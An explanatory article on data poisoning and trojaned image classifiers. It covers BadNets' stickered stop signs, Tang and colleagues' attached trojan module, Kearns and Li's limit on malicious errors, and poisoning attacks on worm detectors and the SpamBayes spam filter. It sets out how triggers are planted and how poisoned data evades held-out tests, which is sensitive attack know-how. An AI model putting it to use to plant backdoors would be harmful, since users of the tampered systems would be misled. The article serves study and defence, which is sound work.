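# Data poisoning and trojaned image classifiers: road signs, BadNets and the "embarrassingly simple" trojan attack

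## Image classifiers, training sets and backdoors

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the name of a road sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a classifier that appears only when the picture carries a secret mark, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a sign or a few altered pixels. When it is present, the classifier returns a label the attacker picked in advance, called the target label; otherwise, it works normally.

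The best-known way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the network trained on them misbehaves. An attacker can also plant one in a network that has already been trained, without altering the training data.

### From labelled pictures to a working network

A network treats a picture as a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early and influential paper on backdoors, give the standard formula for a layer:

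aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs aᵢ₋₁, multiplies them by the weights wᵢ, adds the offsets bᵢ and applies a simple non-linear function φ. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The architecture, which a person normally chooses, is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Training sets the weights (here including the offsets), which often number in the millions.

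Training starts from a set of images with correct labels. For each image, the algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It searches for weights that make the sum of these losses small by taking a small batch of images, slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times. The procedure includes no definition of a stop sign, so the network can learn any pattern linking pixels to labels that lowers the loss. A sticker that always appears with one label is a very easy pattern to learn.

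A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and measure accuracy on those. Backdoor researchers have made heavy use of one dataset divided this way, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video shot from a car on German roads (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It contains 51,840 images in 43 classes, showing more than 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each sign taken as the car drew nearer. The team put all images of a sign in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the test set would have contained near-copies of training images. On the 12,630 test images, the best system in the 2011 competition scored 99.46%, compared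 with 98.84% for the average human and 99.22% for the best one.

A held-out test set can become less reliable when teams repeatedly use it to tune their systems. In January 2011, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's organisers complained on its news page that some teams were submitting large numbers of results for this purpose, and they limited each team to ten submissions.

Many users never train a network from scratch. In 2017 that could take weeks on many graphics processors, as Gu and his co-authors point out, while adapting an existing network took a few hours on one. These users download a pre-trained model, which is a file of weights with its architecture, and continue training it on a smaller set of images for the new task. This is called fine-tuning. It may adjust all the weights a little, or the user may replace and retrain only the last few layers. Either way, much of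 what the network learned in the first training run remains. The file may come with the name of a well-known dataset, but the user has no simple way to confirm that the model was trained only on that dataset.

### What counts as a backdoor

A successfully backdoored network scores high on two measurements. The first is the share of trigger-free test images that it labels correctly. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), calls this benign accuracy, but clean accuracy is the more common name. The second is the attack success rate, the share of images carrying the trigger that the network gives the target label.

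What counts as a high attack success rate or high clean accuracy is partly a matter of convention. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gives an attack success rate above 90% as an example. Clean accuracy is naturally judged by what the user would accept from an honest network, and Gu and his co-authors assume that the user sets a minimum accuracy on held-out images and rejects any network that falls below it. Careful experimenters also exclude images that already belong to the target class when they compute the attack success rate, because labeling a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" is not evidence of an attack.

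Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, put the whole idea into one line:

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1

Here x is the picture and y is the network's final list of probabilities. The function f is the clean classifier, h detects the trigger, and g is the attacker's rule. If the picture has no trigger, h(x) is 0, so the first term vanishes and the output is f(x). If the trigger is present, h(x) is 1 and the output is g(x).

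The attack can also work when h(x) is between 0 and 1. Suppose f gives a picture of a stop sign a probability of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit", while g gives "speed limit" a probability of 1. If a dirty or half-hidden trigger produces h(x) = 0.6, the final probabilities are 0.62 for "speed limit" and 0.36 for "stop", so the attack still works. The label flips once h(x) passes about 0.46. The same arithmetic applies when the detector reacts to innocent pictures, which is the attacker's main worry because it reveals the backdoor.

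Tang and colleagues say that a network trained on poisoned data learns h and g implicitly. This is a reasonable description of the network's behaviour, but it does not imply that the network contains a separate detector. They cite earlier work in which switching off the neurons involved in a trojan badly damaged performance on ordinary images, which suggests that the trojan and ordinary classification share parts of the network. In 2017, Gu and his co-authors had sketched a design that kept the two separate, with one network to classify images, a second to detect the trigger and a final layer to merge their outputs. They set it aside because in their scenario the user chooses the architecture and the attacker can change only the weights.

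### One hundred test images

Suppose a test set has 100 road-sign images, ten of which show speed limits. A network without a backdoor labels 95 of the 100 correctly. A second network has a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". None of the 100 images shows a yellow sticker, so the backdoor never activates, and the second network also labels 95 correctly. When the sticker is added to the 90 images that don't show speed limits, the second network labels all 90 "speed limit". Its clean accuracy is 95% and its attack success rate is 100%.

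The owner runs the first test routinely, but would have to know about the sticker to run the second. Enlarging the test set from 100 images to 10,000 would not help if none of them contained the sticker. If one of the original 100 images happened to contain something close enough to the sticker to trigger the backdoor, the score would drop to 94, which would look like one more ordinary mistake.

Guessing is also a poor way to find the trigger. A patch of three by three pixels, each black or white, has 512 possible patterns and fits into a small 28-by-28 image in 676 positions. That makes about 346,000 combinations, not counting colours, other shapes or larger patches.

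Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small experiment of this kind on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They stamped a white three-by-three square into the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, relabelled those images as class 0 and trained three simple classifiers. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 94.80% on clean digits, against 94.75% without poison, and the attack success rate was 100%. Across every dataset, model and poisoning rate, the attack success rate lay between 96.67% and 100%, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points. The experiment used tiny grey images, classical models rather than deep networks, and a single random seed, so the exact figures are weak evidence about road signs. But in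 most of these runs, an owner who checked only the clean score would have seen no sign of the attack.

### Two stickered stop signs

Two different attacks on an image classifier can look the same from the roadside. In both, a stop sign has something stuck on it and the classifier reads it as a speed limit.

The first road sign example comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a classifier on untampered images of US road signs, to 91% accuracy. Then, with full access to the finished network, they used an algorithm to search for a pattern that would change its answer from "stop" to "speed limit 45". The search averaged over many views of the sign, because a pattern that works at one distance may fail at another. It confined the changes to patches that resemble graffiti and penalised colours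 that a printer cannot reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers, placed on a real stop sign, produced the wrong label in 100% of the stationary test images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers cropped each image by hand to match those used in the search, and with rougher cropping the rate of "speed limit 45" answers fell to about 70%.

That sign is an adversarial example, an input altered to fool an honestly trained network with no backdoor. In the formula, g and h are absent, and f itself misclassifies the picture.

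The second sign carries a plain yellow Post-it note, as in the experiments of Gu and his co-authors. An honestly trained network would still classify the sign as a stop sign, but this network misclassifies it because the attacker trained the network to respond to the note. BadNets uses the same comparison in its formal definition, which requires a backdoored network to give a different answer from an honestly trained one on inputs with the trigger.

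Eykholt and colleagues needed the finished network before they could search for a pattern, and then had to accept whatever the search produced. An attacker with a backdoor chooses the mark first, and can choose one that attracts no attention. Tang and colleagues add that an adversarial pattern usually suits one particular input, while a trigger works on all of them. That distinction is less reliable, because the graffiti stickers worked across many photographs of a stop sign, and other researchers have found single patterns that fool a network on many different images. It is safer to distinguish the two attacks by whether the weakness arose naturally or was put there on purpose. Repairing a network's natural blind spots would not remove a rule that somebody had deliberately added.

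### Poisoning without a trigger

Data poisoning includes more than backdoors. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sorts existing attacks by aim. Besides backdoor attacks, it lists availability attacks, meant to lower accuracy in general, and targeted attacks, meant to make the model fail on a few chosen inputs.

An availability attack gives the victim a worse classifier. Khan and Abusager simulated one by assigning random wrong labels to part of the training set. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00% on digits. That drop is easy to notice, but the random forest lost only 0.75 points under the same treatment, less than one of the linear models lost to a backdoor on the clothing images. A drop in clean accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell an availability attack from a backdoor, although surveys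 often say that it reveals availability attacks. The difference is that a backdoor uses a trigger.

Targeted poisoning is closer to a backdoor. As *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) explains, one predefined image sets it off, and the attacker does not alter that image. One can think of an h that equals 1 for a single photograph. The test with 100 images would probably miss this too, because the score stays at 95 unless that photograph is among them. The attack works only on that photograph, whereas a backdoor works on any stop sign, provided somebody attaches the sticker. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, accordingly describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test data.

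### Where the attacker acts, and who can look

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see, what he can change and what he wants. For backdoors, the main question is where the attacker gets in. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) distinguishes poisoning only the data, both poisoning the data and interfering with training, and modifying the model directly. Li and his co-authors make nearly the same distinctions, based on whether the user gets a dataset, a training service or a finished model from a third party.

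| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker can change | What the user can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images, labels or both | The data, the training run and the finished network |
| Training run | The data actually used, the training settings and the weights | The finished network, and the user's own copy of the data |
| Finished model | Weights and structure | The network if the user has its files, otherwise only its answers |

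A user who trains on someone else's data is in the best position, at least in theory, because they can inspect everything. In practice they may not, since a person viewing one image per second would need more than 14 hours to go through GTSRB once, and GTSRB is small by current standards. A crude attack leaves stop signs with the label "speed limit", which a patient checker can find. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries the label a human would give it, so checking labels against pictures doesn't reveal the poisoning.

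A training service can plant a backdoor even if the user's copy of the data is clean. It can add poisoned examples on its own machines, change the training settings or, as Gu and his co-authors note, set the weights by hand. It must return the architecture the user ordered, because the user would notice an extra component. The user can then only inspect the returned network or fine-tune it on clean images in the hope of weakening the backdoor.

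The third case is model tampering, in which the attacker changes a trained network's weights or structure. (NIST classes control over a model's parameters as "model poisoning", a term that overstates its similarity to data poisoning.) The attack by Tang and colleagues is an example. The attacker adds a small module to a finished network, without access to the training data and without changing the existing weights. Auditing the network's training set would therefore not reveal the attack.

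Besides these three cases, *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) counts trojans hidden in software libraries and in hardware. For the three cases, Li and his co-authors point out that an attack designed for the data also works for someone who runs the training or supplies the model, since that person can poison data too, and that defences carry over in the opposite direction. Anyone who holds the files can use a method that examines the finished network, but a method that examines the training data helps only those who know which data the network was trained on.

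## Corrupted training data before deep learning

The idea that somebody might tamper with training data is almost as old as the mathematical theory of learning from examples. Leslie Valiant published a founding model of that theory in 1984 and extended it a year later to cover errors. In the extended model, each training example has a fixed chance of being corrupted, and a corrupted example can be anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (first presented in 1988), asked how much corruption any learning algorithm could tolerate.

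The adversary in Kearns and Li's model knows the rule the algorithm is trying to learn, how often each kind of example occurs and what state the algorithm is in, and has unlimited computing power. The adversary can change a label, alter the example itself or supply something that would never occur naturally. Kearns and Li meant the model to cover faulty equipment as much as sabotage. They assumed the worst case because they saw no good reason to expect errors in real systems to follow a simple pattern.

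### The limit on malicious errors

Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below e once the corrupted share of the examples reaches

e / (1 + e)

For e = 5%, this is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A developer can't guarantee accuracy above 95% if an adversary controls 4.8% of the training set. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the adversary's share stays the same. A faster computer doesn't help either. The theorem requires only that two of the rules the algorithm chooses from overlap without either containing the other, and that some example falls under neither.

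The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data but have different correct answers. Suppose an algorithm has to learn which signs count as stop signs, and there are two unusual kinds, hand-painted and miniature. Under rule A, hand-painted signs count and miniature ones don't, while rule B is the reverse. In each situation, the unusual kind that counts makes up 5% of real stop signs.

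Suppose 1,050 examples are labelled "stop", and 50 of them come from the adversary. If rule A is true, the honest examples are 950 ordinary stop signs and 50 hand-painted ones, and the adversary adds 50 miniature ones. If rule B is true, the honest examples are 950 ordinary signs and 50 miniature ones, and the adversary adds 50 hand-painted ones. The algorithm receives the same mixture in both cases. The adversary does the same with the examples labelled "not stop", so the data fit both rules equally well, and any classifier with an error below 5% under one rule has an error of at least 5% under the other. The formula follows because the adversary needs as many fakes as there are honest examples of the rare kind to make the rules indistinguishable, and 50 out of 1,050 is 4.8%.

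Kearns and Li also showed that, for a finite set of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works, given enough examples, as long as the corrupted share is below e/4, or 1.25% for e = 5%. Finding that rule may take impractically long, and the number of examples needed grows quickly near the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the corrupted share is Δ below the limit, the algorithm needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how varied the available rules are, so halving Δ quadruples the first term.

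Random label errors are much easier to cope with than errors chosen by an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, provided that fewer than half of them flip. This is roughly because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for each kind of example. An adversary can instead concentrate the errors where uncorrupted examples are scarce. In the paper's adversarial models, the error still essentially cannot fall below the corrupted share of the data.

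### Why the limit doesn't cover backdoors

The limit concerns error on ordinary inputs, where a backdoored classifier does well. Kearns and Li measure error on the distribution that the honest examples come from. They point out that an algorithm can more or less ignore examples that hardly ever occur there, since these add almost nothing to the error. Stop signs with yellow stickers are that rare, so a classifier can misread them and still have low error.

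If an attacker controls 1% of the training set, which is below 1.25%, a suitable algorithm can guarantee an error under 5% in the setting of the positive result. A classifier with a backdoor can still satisfy this guarantee. The adversary in the model can supply training examples that never occur naturally, as a backdoor attacker does, but the model's error measure does not count later mistakes on such inputs. Provable defences against backdoors therefore need a different measure of success.

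Even when the limit is exceeded, the damage may not be visible. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every problem and every adversary, but a particular classifier may still keep its clean accuracy. Khan and Abusager's backdoored random forest did so with 5% of its training images poisoned.

### Misleading worm detectors

By the mid-2000s, security researchers were building software that learned from traffic sent by attackers, so attackers had a practical reason to corrupt training data. Some of this software detected worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine across a network. Because a worm can spread faster than people can react, researchers designed systems that collect suspicious traffic and automatically derive a signature, a pattern that a network filter can use to block further copies.

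Newsome, Karp and Song attacked one of these systems, Polygraph, in *Paragraph* (2006). Polygraph's simplest learner builds a signature from the features, here short strings of bytes, that appear in every captured copy of a worm, and blocks traffic that contains all of them. In the "Dropped Red Herring" attack, the attacker puts 400 meaningless features into every copy, and the learner adds them all to its signature. The attacker then leaves one out, so new copies no longer match. When the learner captures one of these copies, it removes the missing feature from the signature, and the attacker leaves out another, which can be done 400 times in total.

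A simpler version needs no reaction to the defender. Each copy of the worm includes each of the 400 features with probability p. After s captured samples, about 400pˢ features will have appeared in all of them by chance, and the signature will require every one. A new copy contains them all with probability p raised to that number, so the expected share of worms that get through is

1 − p^(400pˢ)

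With p = 0.995 and 100 samples, about 242 meaningless features remain in the signature, and roughly 70% of new copies evade detection. Newsome and his co-authors built such a worm around a real web server exploit, using 800 bytes of padding that the exploit already required. The rates they measured matched the formula.

They also modelled an outbreak among one million vulnerable machines, in which the learner monitored 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. The worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining machines between one captured sample and the next. If the learner needs five samples for a correct signature, the worm stops at 4,990 machines. With the Dropped Red Herring attack, it reaches 330,000. The model favours the defender by assuming that every new signature reaches every machine instantly. However, these are only modelled results, and nobody had widely deployed such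 a system at the time.

Every sample in these attacks is correctly labelled, since the worms really are worms. Newsome and colleagues call an attacker who works this way "delusive". Another group had recently attacked Polygraph by getting harmless traffic mislabelled as a worm. More reliable labelling would prevent that attack but not a delusive one, which resembles later clean-label poisoning.

Polygraph also had a statistical learner that weighed evidence from many features and resisted both red herring attacks, but Newsome and his co-authors found a different weakness in it. An attacker chooses features that occur together in a small part of legitimate traffic and puts some of them in each copy of the worm. Legitimate messages containing the whole set can then look more suspicious than the worm, so the learner has to either block them or let the worm through. The attacker can prepare this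 before finding a vulnerability to exploit, by sending harmless traffic with the chosen features and waiting for the system to store it as an example of normal activity. Polygraph's designers had proposed using old recordings of normal traffic as a precaution, but an old recording may already contain the attacker's traffic.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an "allergy attack", in which the attacker makes a detection system generate a signature that matches legitimate traffic, so that the network blocks its own users. Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a system that treats a machine as suspicious if it makes many failed connection attempts. Two machines under their control first made enough failed attempts to look suspicious, then sent fragments of an ordinary request for a university web page. Autograph then turned these fragments into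 signatures.

The attack produced at least one signature in at least eight of every ten rounds, for all three web pages and every Autograph setting in which the fragments were long enough to use. Chung and Mok had put the original requests on Autograph's list of things never to block, but fragments cut at different points produced new blocks of bytes that weren't on the list. The test ran offline on recorded traffic, so it left out the background noise of a live network.

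One defence is to compare each new signature with a store of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok describe a version of the attack, which earlier researchers had anticipated, that evades this check by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. The addresses of news articles often contain the date, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence, so an attacker can guess part of a future address and get the system to generate a signature that matches it. The signature passes the check because it matches nothing in the store, then blocks legitimate requests once the page appears. Similarly, a held-out test set misses a backdoor because it contains no images with the trigger.

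### Poisoning a spam filter

A spam filter learns from mail that anyone can send, including spammers. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the most informative scores to label a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of his emails, but the filter always trains on them with their correct label, spam.

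The attacker's simplest option is to send emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. After retraining, nearly every ordinary word counts as evidence of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that Nelson and colleagues judged it useless to most people. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

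The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training text because the attack emails were so long. The researchers acknowledge that at 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail combined. At that level, the attacker had written about 86% of the text the filter learned from.

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. He sends spam containing words he expects the bid to contain. Nelson and his co-authors tested this on 20 target emails with an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, which is 6% of the inbox (the paper prints 16%), guessing only 30% of a target's words changed the label of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

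The researchers also tried a defence, Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each incoming email, tests them on 50 other messages and discards the email if it does too much harm. In a preliminary experiment, this caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. But the defence couldn't distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. That attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the 50 test messages may not reveal the damage.

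### Causative and exploratory attacks

The Berkeley group behind the spam experiments also produced an early and widely used classification of attacks on machine learning. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) distinguish causative attacks, in which the attacker influences training through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong. Data poisoning is causative, and the graffiti sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues is exploratory.

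The classification also distinguishes targeted attacks, aimed at a particular input, from indiscriminate ones, aimed at a broad class of inputs. The focused spam attack is targeted, while the dictionary attack is indiscriminate. The classification further separates integrity attacks, which let something harmful through, from availability attacks, which block something legitimate. Each choice is independent of the others, so there are eight combinations.

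One of their hypothetical examples is fairly close to a backdoor. A spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless emails with the same words in a different order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words can't tell the two apart, so it learns to accept the spam before he sends it. The attack is causative and violates integrity, and it works only on messages prepared in advance.

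A backdoor with a trigger is harder to classify as targeted or indiscriminate, because it affects almost any picture, but only after somebody has added the trigger. Barreno and colleagues allow for this by treating the distinction as a spectrum. The attack by Tang and colleagues, which attaches a module to a finished network, fits the scheme even less well. It is neither causative nor exploratory, because it involves no control over training data and doesn't rely on mistakes the classifier already makes. The classification dates from before the trade in pre-trained networks, when training data was the obvious way to attack a learning system.

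### Calculating the most harmful example

The spam and worm attacks relied on a person understanding the learning algorithm and working out which examples would cause errors. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used an algorithm to find the poisoned examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side. An attacker who can add a support vector can therefore directly influence where the boundary lies.

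The attacker in this work knows the training data and the learning method. He copies an existing example, gives it the wrong label and adds it to the training set. He then calculates how a small change to the example would move the boundary and so affect the error on a separate set of labelled examples. He changes the example in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats this until the error stops rising. The calculation works because the boundary moves smoothly with the added example as long as the set of support vectors stays the same.

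Biggio and his co-authors tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1. A single added image raised the error from a few percent to well over ten percent, and did more harm than the same image with only its label changed. The algorithm's changes made the image look more like the digit on its false label. The training sets were small, so one image had far more influence than it would among the tens of thousands in GTSRB. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so an owner with a held-out test set would have noticed the problem.

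### A trojan in a neural network, 2013

In *Neural network Trojan*, Arturo Geigel (2013) described a network that behaved normally until it received one particular input. He trained it on a compromised dataset so that its weights stored a malicious program as well as what it needed for its ordinary task. He also modified the surrounding software to interpret the network's output as instructions for the computer when that input arrived.

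This was a hidden conditional rule, planted partly through training data, four years before BadNets. But the network mainly hid conventional malicious software, and running that software caused the harm. The attack therefore depended on the modified software, which a careful reviewer might find by reading the code. A BadNet runs in unmodified software and only returns a label, and its trigger is a mark that works on many different pictures instead of one special input.

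## BadNets: a stop sign, a Post-it note and a poisoned training set

In 2017, Gu and colleagues at New York University built several networks that read American road signs normally unless a sign had a small sticker on it. They called such a network a BadNet. Wu, Chen and colleagues, who built the BackdoorBench benchmark of attacks and defences, describe BadNets as the first work in backdoor learning. Geigel's 2013 trojan is older, but later researchers mostly adopted the BadNets method. A longer journal version followed in 2019, with Kang Liu as a fourth author and largely the same experiments.

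### What the user checks

In the first of the attack's two scenarios, a user can't afford to train a network and pays somebody else to do it. She specifies the architecture, and the trainer sends back a file of weights. She accepts the network if its accuracy on her held-out images reaches a target a*, and she checks nothing else. The target may come from her knowledge of the task, a simpler model she trained in-house or her contract with the trainer.

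The attacker is the trainer, and he has to meet two conditions:

accuracy of F′ on the user's held-out images ≥ a*

F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F\*(x) for every picture x with P(x) = 1

F′ is the network the attacker returns, and F\* is the one that honest training would have produced. P(x) is 1 if the picture carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants for that picture. P and l correspond to h and g in Tang and colleagues' formula, except that h can also take values between 0 and 1. Because l depends on the picture, the attacker can have stop signs labelled as speed limits, swap two classes, or accept any wrong label.

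The attacker never sees the user's held-out images, so he can't tune the network to them. He also has to keep the architecture she ordered, so he can't add a separate network to detect the trigger.

In the second scenario, the user downloads a trained network from an online collection and adapts it to a related task with her own private images. The collection usually names a public dataset on which the network was, as Gu and colleagues put it, "purportedly" trained. The attacker now needs high accuracy on both the original task and, after the user's retraining, the new one, but wrong answers on the new task when the trigger is present. He must achieve this without knowing the user's images or taking part in the retraining.

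In both scenarios, the attacker controls the whole first training run, which gives him much more power than slipping some pictures into a dataset would. He poisons the data because training is a convenient way to find weights that make the network behave as he wants.

### Handwritten digits with one bright pixel

The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the label he wants and adds them to the training set. Then he trains the network in the normal way. The originals stay in the set with their correct labels, so the network receives the same handwritten 7 twice, once plain and labelled 7, and once with a bright pixel and labelled 8. Because the two images differ only in that pixel, the network has to use it to get a low loss on both.

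The researchers first tried this on MNIST, with a small standard network of two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. (A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each one matches at each place. A fully connected layer combines all the outputs of the layer before it.) Trained on unpoisoned data, the network classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. The researchers used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Unlike photographs of roads, ordinary MNIST images are always dark in this corner, as the researchers had checked, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

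They tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. The networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.5% for the clean network. The least reliable attack, which turned 1 into 5, failed on 0.09% of images with the pixel, or about one in 1,100.

A harder version of the attack raised the label of every stamped digit by one, so that a 3 became a 4. The network then had to recognise both the pixel and the digit. It misread 0.48% of ordinary digits and failed to give the attacker's intended answer on 0.56% of stamped ones, which is about the error rate of a network trained on clean data when it reads ordinary digits.

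Gu and colleagues also tested training sets in which 10%, 33% or 50% of the images were stamped. More poison made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse at reading ordinary digits, but all the error rates were between about 0.5% and 1.1%. They call 10% a relatively small fraction, which it is for a trainer who controls the whole set. An outsider would have to get about 6,000 stamped and mislabelled digits into MNIST's training set of 60,000 images.

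In some of these runs, the researchers had to change the normal step size or the number of images in each batch before the error on the training set would come down. A dishonest trainer can change these settings, but someone who only supplies images can't, so the digit results may overstate what poisoned data could achieve alone.

### Three stickers on American road signs

A road-sign system in a car has to find the signs in a photograph before it can classify them. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time, which has three parts. The first converts the photograph into a grid of visual features, the second proposes rectangles that might contain a sign, and the third decides whether each rectangle contains a sign and, if so, which type. The images came from a dataset of 8,612 photographs of American road signs, in which each sign is marked with a rectangle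 and a label. The dataset has many sign types, but the network only had to distinguish three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. To make a poisoned example, the researchers pasted a trigger into a copy of a training photograph, using the rectangle to set the sticker's position and size. The dataset doesn't record the angle of each sign, so a sign photographed from the side got a sticker that faced the camera.

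For each trigger, *BadNets* trained one network to read stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and another to give any stickered sign a random wrong label. It doesn't state what share of the road-sign training set was poisoned. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the random-label attack by adding a stickered copy of each of their 6,889 training images, so half of the enlarged set was poisoned.

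These are the published results of the stop-sign attack, in percent:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

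The backdoor works about as often as the network classifies ordinary signs correctly. But a sticker also hides part of the sign, so a network trained on clean data might make some of the same mistakes, and the published table doesn't show how often. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg provide that comparison in the notes they released with their code, which report a second run on a slightly different split of the images. In that run, the clean network classified fewer than 1.5% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits, while the three BadNets did so in 90.9% to 92.1% of cases.

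For the random-label attack, the BadNets paper itself compares the backdoored network with one trained on clean data, using the yellow square. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The network trained on clean data classified 82.0% correctly, down from 90.0% without the sticker, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. The
 square therefore reduces accuracy even without a backdoor, but by much less.

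In the last test of this series, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's score for one picture, not a success rate. The rule it had learned from digitally pasted squares carried over to real paper, but a single photograph doesn't show how well the trigger works at other distances and angles.

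### How much accuracy the backdoor costs

The attacker's first condition is that the user notices nothing. In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues state that accuracy on clean images falls by less than 1% compared with an honest network, but this is true of only two of the four BadNets with published road-sign figures. The yellow-square network loses 0.7 points and the flower network gains 0.2, while the bomb network loses 2.9. The random-label network scores 86.4% on clean signs, a loss of 3.6 points that the researchers describe as marginal.

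The averages also hide larger changes within the classes. They are consistent with weighting by number of signs, with speed limits making up little more than a fifth of the total and warning signs nearly half. If each class counted equally, the honest network would score 89.7% and the BadNets 88.0%, 85.4% and 89.2%. The bomb network classified 76.3% of speed limits correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honest network, so it misread roughly twice as many. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected it if she had some idea of what an honest network would score.

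In the first run, all three BadNets lost accuracy on speed limits, the class the attacker had filled with stickered stop signs. The second run makes it doubtful that the poison was the cause. In the released notes, Gu and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy on speed limits for the honest network, 82.1% for the BadNet with the yellow-square trigger and 84.1% for each of the other two. The honest network's accuracy on this class differed by five points between the two runs with no poison involved, so the measure is evidently noisy. The largest loss in any class in the second run was 2.3 points, for stop signs in the yellow-square network.

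The notes therefore support the claim of little lost accuracy better than the table in the paper does. Each run trained only one network per trigger, so neither source is precise enough to show whether the typical loss is zero or two percentage points. The attacker needs the network to meet the user's accuracy target. Going by the published averages, a user with a target of 88% would have accepted the networks with the yellow square and flower triggers but rejected the one with the bomb, and a user with a target of 90% would have rejected all three.

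### Neurons that respond to the sticker

To find out how a BadNet recognises its trigger, Gu and colleagues looked at the neurons, the individual units that make up a layer. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer appeared to detect only the bright pixels. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They suggest that because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other objects.

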